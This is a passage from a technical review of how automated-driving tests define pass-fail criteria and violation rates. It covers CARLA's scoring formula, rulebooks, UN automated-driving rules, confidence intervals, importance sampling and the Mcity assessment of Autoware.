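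Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, learn a risk measure from ordinary driving instead of specifying how drivers react. The measure can be converted to a probability, and they tested it on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. Identifying dangerous moments is easier than estimating the probability of a crash accurately. If the estimates are accurate, situations with an estimated risk of 1% should end in a crash about once in every hundred cases. Checking this requires data on many situations in which nothing happened, as well as records of crashes.

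## Choosing between yes-or-no, graded and combined criteria

Testers can give a run a yes-or-no verdict, a graded score or some combination of the two, and the choice can decide which driving system looks safer. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a driving system by trial and error in CARLA. In one experiment, the team removed the penalty for collisions from the training. When tested afterwards, an older method called VLM-RL averaged 0.13 collisions per run, at a mean collision speed of 4.6 km/h. The team's own method, DriveVLM-RL, collided more often but less severely, averaging 0.20 collisions per run at 0.7 km/h.

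### The case for each

A yes-or-no verdict is clear and hard to dispute, because anyone with the log and the definition can recount the collisions. Nobody has to decide how many near-misses are as bad as one crash. But a collision count gives a scrape in a car park the same weight as a fatal impact, and it doesn't show how close the other runs came to a collision.

Graded measures provide information from every run, which makes them much better for guiding a search. Suppose a tester wants to know how small the starting gap in the cut-in must be to cause a collision. With starting gaps of 60 m and 50 m, a collision oracle returns "pass" both times, which doesn't help the tester choose the next gap to try. The smallest gaps during those runs are 46.7 m and 36.7 m, so each metre taken off the starting gap takes a metre off the smallest gap, and the tester can work out that collisions begin at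 a starting gap of about 13.3 m. Real driving systems rarely respond this linearly, but even a rough trend shows which direction to search in.

However, someone has to choose the measure and the threshold, and the result may not correspond to harm. For example, a search that minimises distance may mostly find cars passing safely in neighbouring lanes.

Either kind of criterion can reward a car for barely moving. In the main test by Huang and colleagues, the car using a method called VLM-RM had no collisions, but it averaged 0.08 km/h and covered less than 4 m per run. A safety criterion therefore needs to be paired with a check on progress.

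### Hard rules and limits on frequency

Combined criteria can forbid some events outright and limit how often others may happen. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) presents such a framework, designed for MUSICC, a British scenario library intended for the official approval of automated vehicles. Approval would involve too many runs for people to review, so a program has to apply the criteria.

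A breach of any of the framework's five requirements either fails the whole system or receives a severity level, for example on a four-level scale from S0 (cosmetic damage) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

| Requirement | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | Any collision fails the system if all other road users behaved reasonably |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | The collision receives a severity level |
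| Obey traffic rules | The breach fails the system if others behaved reasonably, and otherwise receives a severity level |
| Leave reasonable safety margins | The breach receives a severity level, always lower than that of a collision |
| Be considerate to other road users | The breach receives a severity level |

Grading violations by severity would resolve a problem with the four-part definition of a safety violation described earlier, under which swerving over a solid line to avoid a merging car counts as much as hitting the car. If the other car merged unreasonably, crossing the line would receive only a low severity level.

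A severity level from one run doesn't decide anything by itself. The regulator sets a limit $\lambda_i$ for each level $i$: no functional scenario may cause outcomes of that severity or worse more than $\lambda_i$ times per hour of driving. If functional scenario $n$ occurs $e_n$ times per hour in real traffic, the acceptable share of runs with such an outcome is

$$a_{i,n} = \frac{\lambda_i}{e_n}.$$

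Suppose a typical car meets two cut-ins per hour, and the regulator allows a serious injury from cut-ins once in a million hours. The acceptable share of cut-ins that cause serious injury is then 10⁻⁶ / 2, or one in two million. If the regulator allows a reduced safety margin once every ten hours, the acceptable share of cut-ins that reduce the margin is 0.1 / 2, or one in twenty.

The words "or worse" are needed because, without them, a system that often left too little space could improve its record on safety margins by crashing instead.

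The calculation is valid only if the concrete test cases within each functional scenario occur in the same proportions as on real roads. Testers therefore cannot compare results from a generator that searches for dangerous cut-ins with the limit. They can still run more cases from the demanding functional scenarios, because the framework judges each functional scenario separately.

A drawback of that separate treatment is that the total risk allowed depends on how finely the testers divide up traffic. If they split cut-ins into those by cars and those by lorries, each occurring once an hour, the acceptable share doubles to one in a million for each group, although the traffic is the same. Myers and Saigol ask for a suitable level of detail but do not specify one.

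Serious outcomes are also so rare that even millions of runs may not be enough to tell whether a system meets the limit. Myers and Saigol suggest relying on less serious outcomes then, since minor and major accidents tend to rise and fall together. That link may be weaker for self-driving vehicles.

Under the hard rules, a single breach in any run fails the entire system, so a false collision in the simulator could fail it too. The result also depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable" behaviour by other road users. Myers and Saigol leave the detailed rules and numerical limits to later work.

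They considered using a reference driver instead, but objected that the regulator would have to build and verify its own driving program, and that developers might have to copy that program's decisions if their systems had to match it in every scenario. Waymo's method largely avoids the second problem by comparing totals for groups of scenarios.

### Weighted scores and the CARLA leaderboard

Another approach is to turn everything into one number. The main result on CARLA's leaderboard is the *driving score*, which for each route is

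$$\text{driving score} = R \times P, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

- $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed.
- $P$ is the infraction penalty, which is 1 for a clean run and falls towards 0 as infractions accumulate.
- $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$.
- $c_j$ is the weight of that type: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

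The leaderboard's newer infractions, listed earlier, have weights of up to 0.4. The final score is the average over all routes. A car that never moves gets zero.

A car can get a high average score despite a serious collision. Suppose a car completes ten routes, nine of them without an infraction, and hits a pedestrian on the tenth. The tenth route scores 100 × 1/(1 + 1) = 50, so the car's average is (9 × 100 + 50) / 10 = 95. Another car that commits no infractions but stops after 94% of every route scores 94, so it ranks below the car that hit a pedestrian.

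The weights also imply some odd equivalences, since running four stop signs lowers the score as much as hitting one pedestrian. Each additional collision on a route lowers the score by less than the one before, so the average also depends on how collisions are spread across routes. A car that completes two routes and hits one pedestrian on each averages 50. If it hits both pedestrians on the same route and drives the other cleanly, it averages 66.7.

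CARLA changed its formula in March 2025 because teams had learned to exploit the old one. Penalties used to compound, so a system could score more by ending a route early than by driving on and risking more infractions. Suppose each infraction multiplies the score by 0.6 and a system commits one infraction in each fifth of the route. It would score 14.4 if it stopped after 40% of the route but 7.8 if it finished. Under the current formula, with a weight of 0.7 per infraction, the same system would score 16.7 at 40% and 22.2 at the end. Because the new penalties are generally milder, CARLA advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

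The new formula rewards a car for continuing, sometimes at an alarming risk to pedestrians. Imagine a car that has driven 95% of a route without an infraction. If it stops, it scores 95. If it continues with a 9% chance of hitting a pedestrian, its expected score is 0.91 × 100 + 0.09 × 50 = 95.5, so a system designed to maximise the score would continue.

Another limitation of averages is that they estimate risk only if the routes represent real driving, as Li and colleagues discuss in their study of four end-to-end systems. For deliberately dangerous tests, they recommend examining each incident to see whether the vehicle could have avoided it. Their case-by-case verdicts differed significantly from the leaderboard's results, and they concluded that testers need both kinds of evaluation.

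### Strict priority orders

A weighted score always allows enough minor offences to outweigh a serious one. A *rulebook* prevents this by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives a run a violation score, which is zero if the run obeys the rule. In the simplest case, with rules $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_m$ from most to least important, run $x$ is better than run $y$ if

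$$r_k(x) < r_k(y) \text{ for some } k, \quad\text{and}\quad r_j(x) = r_j(y) \text{ for all } j < k.$$

The better run is the one that does better on the most important rule on which the two differ. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the lane and obeying stop signs, swerving over a line is always better than hitting a car, and hitting a pedestrian is worse than missing any number of stop signs.

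In the earlier comparison of violation lists, the invented system A hit four pedestrians or cyclists in 100 runs, and the invented system B hit six. If the top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, A ranks higher whatever other violations occurred. A also ranks higher with CARLA's weights for collisions and red lights, scoring 94.3 to B's 92.9 if every route is completed. However, the scores differ by only 1.4 points, even though B hit 50% more people.

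A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked, for example if nobody can say whether speeding is worse than crossing a solid line. If the only violation in one run is speeding and the only violation in another is crossing a solid line, the rulebook ranks neither run above the other. This may be appropriate, but it is inconvenient for anyone who needs a complete ranking.

Ranking criteria in strict order of priority can lead to absurd results. If collision risk comes first, the tiniest reduction in risk justifies any amount of delay, and the safest car is often one that stays parked. One remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. This can happen, for example, when collisions come first, getting stuck comes second, and collision rates within one percentage point of each other count as equal.

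| System | Runs with a collision | Runs in which it got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0% | 3% |
| Q | 1.8% | 2% |
| R | 2.6% | 1% |

Q beats P because their collision rates tie and Q gets stuck less often. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because P's collision rate is more than a point lower. Fixed bands, such as 0–1% and 1–2%, would prevent this cycle, though a system just above a boundary would then lose to one just below it.

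### Evidence that the choice matters

The choice of criteria also affects rankings of real programs. In *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) tested 474 path-planning programs that students had written for an online course. They ran each program 30 times and ranked the programs by three sets of criteria, based on the course's grading rubric, the 2019 CARLA Challenge and Apollo's testing tools. One pair of rankings correlated strongly, but the other two pairs only moderately.

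In a more recent study, Huang and colleagues trained systems in one CARLA town and tested them in four unfamiliar ones. The table shows averages over those four towns for three training methods, this time with the normal collision penalties.

| Method | Successful runs | Collisions per run | Mean collision speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 14.3% | 0.33 | 10.8 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 6.8% | 0.22 | 11.0 km/h |
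| DriveVLM-RL | 5.8% | 0.29 | 4.9 km/h |

A different system performs best on each criterion. DriveVLM-RL has the lowest success rate but by far the lowest collision speed, which Huang and colleagues present as a safety advantage that persists in new places.

The differences in success are small. If each town had ten routes and each method had three training runs, as in the main test, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 7 of 120 test drives and VLM-RL in 8. All three methods generalised poorly.

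Mean collision speed can also be misleading, because it covers only runs that ended in a collision. A system with the same number of serious crashes but more harmless bumps would have a lower mean. Multiplying collisions per run by mean collision speed in each town removes this effect. Averaged over the four towns, the result is 1.7 km/h for DriveVLM-RL, 2.7 for VLM-RL and 3.1 for ChatScene-PPO. DriveVLM-RL still has the lowest result, but its advantage over VLM-RL falls from 55% to 37%.

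#### Do people agree with the criterion?

A criterion may be consistent and still differ from what people regard as unsafe. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined this in *AUTOMT* for *metamorphic testing*, which changes one thing in a scene and checks whether the driving system responds in the expected direction. If testers add a pedestrian to the road, for example, the car should slow down. They do not need to know the correct speed, only that it should be lower than before.

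Fifteen licensed drivers watched 118 pairs of original and altered videos and judged whether the system's predicted speed or steering was reasonable. The table compares their judgements with the automatic verdicts.

| Automatic verdict | Drivers found the motion unreasonable | Drivers found it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| No violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers' judgements matched the criterion in 66.2% of cases (29.3% + 36.9%), compared with about 50% expected by chance given these proportions. The drivers found a third of the automatically detected violations reasonable, and the criterion missed 39% of the cases they found unreasonable.

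In one example, the alteration added a red light. The system slowed down, which satisfied the criterion, but the drivers expected it to stop. In another, the alteration added snow. The system kept its speed, which violated the criterion, but the drivers thought the speed was safe. Both verdicts depended only on whether the car slowed down, while the drivers also considered how fast it was going. A graded criterion might have come closer to their judgement.

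The drivers did not agree much among themselves either. Their *kappa* was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No automatic criterion could match all of them, so 66.2% is less disappointing than it appears. The study also used edited videos rather than a simulator, and nobody saw what would have happened next. It provides better evidence that "unsafe" is a matter of judgement than of how accurate such criteria are in closed-loop tests.

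### The UN rules of June 2026

The new UN rules on automated driving leave much of the choice of criteria to manufacturers. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the six-month objection period for Regulation No. 185 runs until the end of January 2027.

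The central requirement of the global regulation on automated driving systems is a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. This wording appears in the January draft, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website on vehicle regulation, lists late amendments for the adopted version, including changes to numbering, fallback requirements and data recording, but none to this standard.

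To show that a system meets the requirement, the manufacturer submits a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer must also have an audited system for managing safety, and must monitor its vehicles and report on them after they go on sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained at a UN meeting in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

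A safety case can still contain pass-fail tests, but the manufacturer has to justify the criteria instead of just meeting a fixed list. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general, technology-neutral standard of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it and allow for national differences. They could use a reference driver, an approach based on how the vehicle should behave, or both, and the authorities would not presume any one approach was better.

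This flexibility is useful because developers could tune their systems to a fixed set of tests, and the same tests could hardly suit both a motorway lorry and a city robotaxi. But two manufacturers could present violation rates based on different definitions, reference drivers and test cases, and both could claim to meet the standard. The comparison of three reference drivers showed that the choice of driver alone can change the verdict on many collisions. Approval authorities will therefore have to assess the criterion as well as the result. Myers and Saigol had hoped to avoid such judgements with rules that a program could apply, because they considered comparisons with a "careful and competent" driver subjective.

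European Union rules for fully automated vehicles combine the two approaches. They set performance requirements and tests, and supplement these with the manufacturer's documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

### Which criterion for which purpose

Graded measures are the most useful for debugging, provided that developers keep them separate. A fall in the lowest TTC after a software update can reveal a problem before any run ends in a collision, and a separate value for each rule helps to locate the cause. A single driving score would mix late braking with missed stop signs. Saving the speeds and distances from each run, as a CARLA extension by Myers and Saigol does, also lets developers rescore old runs when the criteria change.

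A good way to *compare systems* is to count each type of event on the same test cases and report impact speeds and the share of routes completed. A combined score is convenient for a leaderboard, but its weights are value judgements. Researchers can check how much the weights matter by recalculating the ranking with several sets of them. If one system has fewer and milder collisions of every type and completes more routes, any sensible weighting will put it first. If the order changes with the weights, as it probably would for the three methods in unfamiliar towns, the separate results are more informative than a single ranking.

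Approval requires an absolute standard, since the best of several systems may still be too dangerous. Hard rules suit failures that have no reasonable excuse, such as driving into a stationary car in plain view. Limits on frequency at each level of severity are better suited to collisions that even a good driver might not always avoid. Checking those limits requires test cases that reflect real traffic and enough runs to estimate how often rare events occur. Near-misses can support the case for approval, but they cannot replace evidence about collisions because their link to crashes is uncertain.

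## Calculating a violation rate and its uncertainty

A limit such as one serious injury in a million hours is useful only if testers can tell whether a driving system meets it. That depends partly on how they calculate the violation rate, and studies differ in what they divide the number of violations by.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose testers run 100 test cases three times each. The 300 runs cover 600 miles in 30 hours and include 120 conflicts, meaning encounters in which someone had to brake or swerve to avoid a crash. There are 24 violations, each in a different run and each during a conflict, and they come from 15 of the test cases.

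| Denominator | Violation rate | What else affects the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 24 / 300 = 8% | The length of each run |
| Test cases | 15 / 100 = 15% | The number of runs per test case |
| Miles | 24 / 600 = 4 per 100 miles | The type of road |
| Hours | 24 / 30 = 0.8 per hour | The car's speed |
| Conflicts | 24 / 120 = 20% | The definition of a conflict |

Testers usually count a test case as failed if any of its runs contains a violation, so the share of failed cases rises as they add runs per case. If each run has an independent 10% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in three runs is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. Rates per hour make slow cars look safer. A car that crashes once every 1,000 miles crashes once per 100 hours at 10 mph and three times per 100 hours at 30 mph.

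A system can have a low violation rate per mile because it was driven on easy roads. Li and colleagues call the incident rates that companies publish potentially superficial, because a car can follow another along a motorway for a long way without facing any difficulty. They consider the number of conflicts and their outcomes more informative. But a rate per conflict leaves out the conflicts a car avoids, and Liu and colleagues treat avoiding them as part of safe driving. A car that leaves another driver's blind spot promptly, for example, may never face a dangerous cut-in. Suppose one system gets into 100 conflicts and crashes in 8, while another anticipates most of them, gets into 20 and crashes in 4. The second system has half as many crashes, but its crash rate per conflict is 20%, compared with 8% for the first.

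The field study *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, April 2026) defines "violation rate" differently again, as the percentage of vehicles that committed a particular violation. It monitored 20 self-driving vehicles from research institutions at a national competition in China. The vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. The violation rate for illegal manoeuvres across lane markings was 85% (17 of 20 vehicles).

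This figure shows how many vehicles broke the rule, but not how often each one did. If every vehicle drove all 15 scenarios, there were 300 drives. The share of drives with an illegal manoeuvre could be anywhere from 6%, if each of the 17 vehicles broke the rule once, to 85%, if they broke it on every drive. The number of vehicles with a violation also depends on how many scenarios each one drives. A vehicle with a 10% chance of a violation in each scenario has a 79% chance of at least one in 15 scenarios.

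### The margin of error

Even with a clear denominator, a rate from a limited number of runs is only an estimate. If each run has the same probability $p$ of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of exactly $k$ violations in $n$ runs follows the *binomial distribution*:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The exact binomial method uses $k$ and $n$ to calculate a *95% confidence interval* for $p$, a range of values reasonably compatible with the result. If $p$ is at the lower end, the chance of seeing $k$ or more violations is 2.5%, and if $p$ is at the upper end, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer is 2.5%. The interval narrows as the number of runs grows, even if the observed rate stays at 30%.

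| Violations | Runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7–65% |
| 30 | 100 | 21–40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 27–33% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs. In the field study, 17 of 20 vehicles committed violations, which gives an interval of 62–97%. This interval applies to self-driving vehicles in general only if the competing vehicles were typical of them, which is doubtful.

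Apparent differences between driving systems are often within the margin of error. In the earlier comparison of violation lists, the invented systems A and B had 11 and 16 collisions in 100 runs each. Their intervals are 6–19% and 9–25%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Because both systems drove the same test cases, testers can compare them more sensitively by looking only at the cases with different outcomes. Suppose both systems crashed in the same 10 cases, A alone crashed in 1, and B alone crashed in 6. If the systems were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would still occur 12.5% of the time, so even this comparison would not establish which system is safer.

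### When there are no violations

If 200 independent runs contain no violations, the observed rate is zero, but the true probability may be higher. The chance of 200 clean runs is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound for $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%.$$

A convenient approximation, the *rule of three*, divides 3 by the number of runs, which here also gives 1.5%. A system that commits a violation in one run in 67 on average could therefore pass the whole test, though this is unlikely.

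The rule of three also applies to miles driven, and it explains why road testing takes so long. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving vehicle's rate is no higher, testers would need about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, they would need more.

Showing that the vehicle is *safer* than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose it causes 20% fewer deaths, and testers want 95% confidence in the result and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A standard approximation gives the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the required distance:

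$$\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.8}{0.2^2} \approx 124.$$

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection. At one death per 100 million miles, the required distance is about 12 billion miles, close to the more than 11 billion that Li and colleagues cite for the same confidence and chance of detection. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 500 years to cover it. After each software update, it would also be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

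### Testing against a very low limit

Myers and Saigol use a situation that occurs at least once on most journeys to illustrate how hard it is to check a strict limit. They derive an acceptable rate of one severe outcome per 10 million tests from British statistics on fatal crashes, and then imagine 10 million simulated runs.

If a system's true rate is at the limit, the expected number of severe outcomes is 1, and the probability of exactly $k$ severe outcomes is very close to $e^{-1}/k!$.

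| Severe outcomes in 10 million runs | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A regulator can place the burden of proof on either side. If the manufacturer has to prove that the system is safe, having no severe outcomes in the test is not enough, because a system at the limit has a 37% chance of that result. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need about 30 million runs without a severe outcome. A system ten times safer than the limit would still have a 26% chance of at least one severe outcome in those runs, and would then need further testing.

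If the regulator has to prove that the system is unsafe, two severe outcomes are not enough either. The test should use the chance of two or more, which is 0.26. Myers and Saigol give 0.18, the chance of exactly two, but their conclusion holds because both values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Three severe outcomes would also be inconclusive, since the chance of three or more is 0.08, so the regulator could reject the system only after four.

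Assuming that a system is safe until proven otherwise is therefore risky. A system three times as dangerous as the limit allows would have only a 35% chance of producing four or more severe outcomes in 10 million runs. A regulator that tests many situations separately can also make the opposite mistake and fail a system that meets the limits. With 100 situations and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a system exactly at every limit could fail about five by chance.

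### Duplicate violations

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but many test generators create new test cases by altering earlier ones. Li and colleagues give an example from DoppelTest, a generator in which the driving system under test controls every vehicle. Of its 330 scenarios, 52 ended in accidents, but only 4 of those were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect the ego vehicle's driving.

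The simple accident rate is 52 / 330 = 16%, with a binomial interval of 12–20%. That interval is far too narrow, because it assumes the accidents are independent, and 48 of the 52 are near-copies of the other 4. Testers would have to remove duplicates from the scenarios with and without accidents before calculating a rate. Dividing the 4 distinct accidents by 330 is not enough, since the 278 scenarios without an accident may include duplicates too.

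Repeated runs can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. If a simulator always returns the same result for a given test case, running 50 cases four times each provides 50 independent results, not 200. With no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is then about 6% instead of 1.5%.

Identifying duplicates requires a definition of similarity. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that compare test settings, the paths of the road users, or selected features of the encounter. Comparing settings is quick, but can class two crashes as different just because a parked car in another street has moved. Comparing paths can give too much weight to movements long before the danger arose. Features such as the angle and relative speed at the most dangerous moment are more relevant, but someone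 has to select them.

How to count duplicate crashes depends on what testers are estimating. If they draw situations at random from real traffic and the same fault causes 52 crashes, all 52 belong in the estimate of how often the car will crash. To estimate how many different faults the system has, testers should count the 52 crashes as one fault.

### The mix of easy and hard tests

Suppose driving system A commits a violation in 2% of easy test cases and 10% of hard ones, while system B does so in 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. If $w_c$ is the share of tests in category $c$ and $p_c$ is the violation rate in that category, the overall rate is

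$$R = \sum_c w_c\, p_c.$$

| Mix of tests | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 6% | 10.5% |
| 99% easy, 1% hard | 2.08% | 1.19% |

System A looks safer when the tests are an even mix of easy and hard situations, but system B looks safer when 99% are easy, even though neither system drives differently. The ranking switches when hard situations make up about 9% of tests (one in eleven).

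To estimate a violation rate for real roads, testers need to know how often each type of situation occurs in real driving. This is called its *exposure*, and it is often uncertain. According to De Gelder and colleagues, the exposure classes in ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, differ from one another by a factor of about ten. That is too coarse for choosing between A and B, because B is clearly better if 1% of cases are hard, but A is marginally better if 10% are, with a rate of 2.8% compared with B's 2.9%.

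Recordings of real driving allow more precise estimates, but the estimates for rare situations are still imprecise. One data set that de Gelder and colleagues mention covers 6,000 km of public roads. If a situation occurred six times in that distance, the 95% interval for its frequency would run from 0.4 to 2.2 occurrences per 1,000 km. The review notes that work on scenario exposure has rarely discussed this uncertainty.

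Recordings of human drivers may also be a poor guide to what a self-driving vehicle will face. When Liu and colleagues tested the driving system Autoware, it followed other cars at a median headway of 8.5 seconds. Other drivers are more likely to cut in when the gap is that large, so Autoware would probably meet more cut-ins than the human drivers in the recordings did.

### Correcting for extra hard tests

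Hard cases are so rare in ordinary traffic that testers often include more of them deliberately. They can correct for this with *importance sampling*, which gives each run a weight. If $p(x)$ is the probability of test case $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated violation rate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, I(x_i),$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ contains a violation and 0 if it does not. A situation that is ten times as common in the test as on the road gets a weight of one tenth.

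In the example, suppose that 99% of real situations are easy but testers give system A 500 easy runs and 500 hard ones. An easy run has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, and a hard run has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. With 10 violations in the easy runs and 50 in the hard runs, the estimate is

$$\frac{10 \times 1.98 + 50 \times 0.02}{1000} = 2.08\%,$$

which is the correct rate for the real mix.

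In this case, the additional hard tests make the estimate less precise. Nearly all of A's violations on the road would happen in easy situations, and the test contains only half as many easy situations as an ordinary sample would. The standard error, a measure of the typical chance error, is 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for 1,000 runs from ordinary traffic.

Importance sampling helps most when violations are concentrated in rare situations. Suppose only one situation in 10,000 is hard, and a system crashes in 10% of hard situations and never in easy ones. Testers would need 10 million ordinary runs to see about 100 crashes. If testers instead make half of the runs hard, 2,000 runs produce about the same number of crashes and an equally precise estimate.

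The correction fails if the test leaves out situations in which violations occur. If a generator never creates a motorcycle, weighting the results cannot account for crashes with motorcycles, so the estimated rate will be too low.

Situations that are possible but very unlikely in the test cause a different problem, because their weights are huge. Suppose 1,000 runs contain 21 violations, of which 20 have a weight of 0.01 and one has a weight of 50. The estimate is 5.02%, but without that run it would be 0.02%. A run's weight is the product of the weights at every step, so it can quickly become extreme in a long run. If a generator doubles the probability of what happens at each of ten steps, the run's weight is 1/1,024.

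The weights also depend on an accurate model of real traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate will be wrong however many runs the testers add. Testers cannot apply the correction to many generators that search for violations, because nobody knows how likely the search is to produce a given test case.

Li and colleagues mention another technique, *subset simulation*, which divides a rare event into more common stages. For example, a car might come within 5 m of another in one run out of 100, continue to within 1 m in one of every 100 such runs, and crash in one of every 100 of those. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a crash rate of one in a million. Testers can estimate each probability from a few thousand runs if they can restart the simulation from the runs that reached the previous stage.

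### The Mcity assessment of Autoware

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published an assessment that used both hand-picked situations and importance sampling. They tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan.

The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, covered 14 driving skills with 783 test cases, each run three times. Autoware passed a skill only if it had no collisions in any run, and it passed 6 of the 14.

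Liu and colleagues published an earlier version of the assessment in May 2025. It also had 6 passes out of 14 (its introduction mistakenly gives 8), but the list of passes was different. The 2025 figures in the table are for test cases and the 2026 figures are for runs.

| Situation | Test cases with a collision, May 2025 | Runs with a collision, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 (30%) | 0 of 108 |
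| Following another car | 0 of 40 | 0 of 120 |
| A car drifts over from the next lane | 7 of 46 (15%) | 0 of 108 |
| An oncoming car drifts over | 51 of 51 (100%) | 109 of 153 (71%) |
| Another car turns left across the ego vehicle's path | 21 of 57 (37%) | 165 of 297 (56%) |
| The ego vehicle turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 7 of 273 (3%) |
| Another car turns right ahead of the ego vehicle | 39 of 72 (54%) | 6 of 216 (3%) |
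| The ego vehicle turns right | 11 of 37 (30%) | 36 of 111 (32%) |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 26 of 33 (79%) | 78 of 99 (79%) |
| A pedestrian uses a crossing | 0 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
| The ego vehicle joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 8 of 120 (7%) |
| Another car joins a roundabout | 55 of 74 (74%) | 102 of 222 (46%) |
| A stopped car partly blocks the lane | 0 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| A traffic light turns yellow | 0 of 40 | 0 of 119 |

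Autoware now passes the two tests in which a car moves over from the next lane, but fails when it turns left across traffic or joins a roundabout. Some of the changes may come from different test cases, since cut-ins fell from 46 to 36 and left turns by the car being tested rose from 53 to 91. The number of cases with another car turning right stayed at 72, but collisions in those cases became much rarer. The matching total of 6 therefore doesn't show that Liu and colleagues repeated the test and got the same result.

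The October results look very different depending on whether the denominator is skills or runs. Autoware failed 57% of the skills but had a collision in only 22% of the runs. Because a single collision fails a skill, skills with more runs are harder to pass. If every run had an independent 1% chance of a collision, Autoware would have a 34% chance of passing a skill with 108 runs but only a 6% chance with 273.

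The collision rate in cut-ins could also be above zero, even though no test run ended in a collision. If the 36 cut-in cases were a random sample and repeated runs added no new information, the upper bound on the collision rate would be 8%. Autoware braked at about 2 m/s² in every cut-in run, whether avoiding a collision required 0.1 or 4.9 m/s². Only two of the 108 runs required more than 2 m/s², so the results are weak evidence of how Autoware handles cut-ins that require hard braking.

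Some passes in failed skills were lucky. Autoware did not steer aside in any of the 153 runs in which an oncoming car drifted over, so the 44 runs without a collision are not evidence that it can take evasive action.

Liu and colleagues use a different argument for the skills that Autoware passed. They assume that a system that passes one test case will also pass similar ones, and they choose enough cases to cover the range of situations at "95% confidence". Unlike a binomial confidence interval, this figure depends on the assumption about similar cases. That assumption may not hold, as Li and colleagues tested eight open-source driving systems and found that success in a hard case often did not guarantee success in an easier one.

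On the real track, the team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. It passed all ten test cases, five with a car turning left and five with a dummy child stepping into the road. With so few tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26%, even if the ten cases were a random sample.

#### The crash rate per mile

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates how often Autoware would crash in ordinary traffic. Its route around the simulated site includes traffic lights, roundabouts and left turns across oncoming traffic. The simulated drivers occasionally fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and Liu and colleagues adjusted how often this happens to match real crash data. The simulated drivers had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records. The close match partly results from this adjustment, so it is weaker evidence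 of realism than it may seem.

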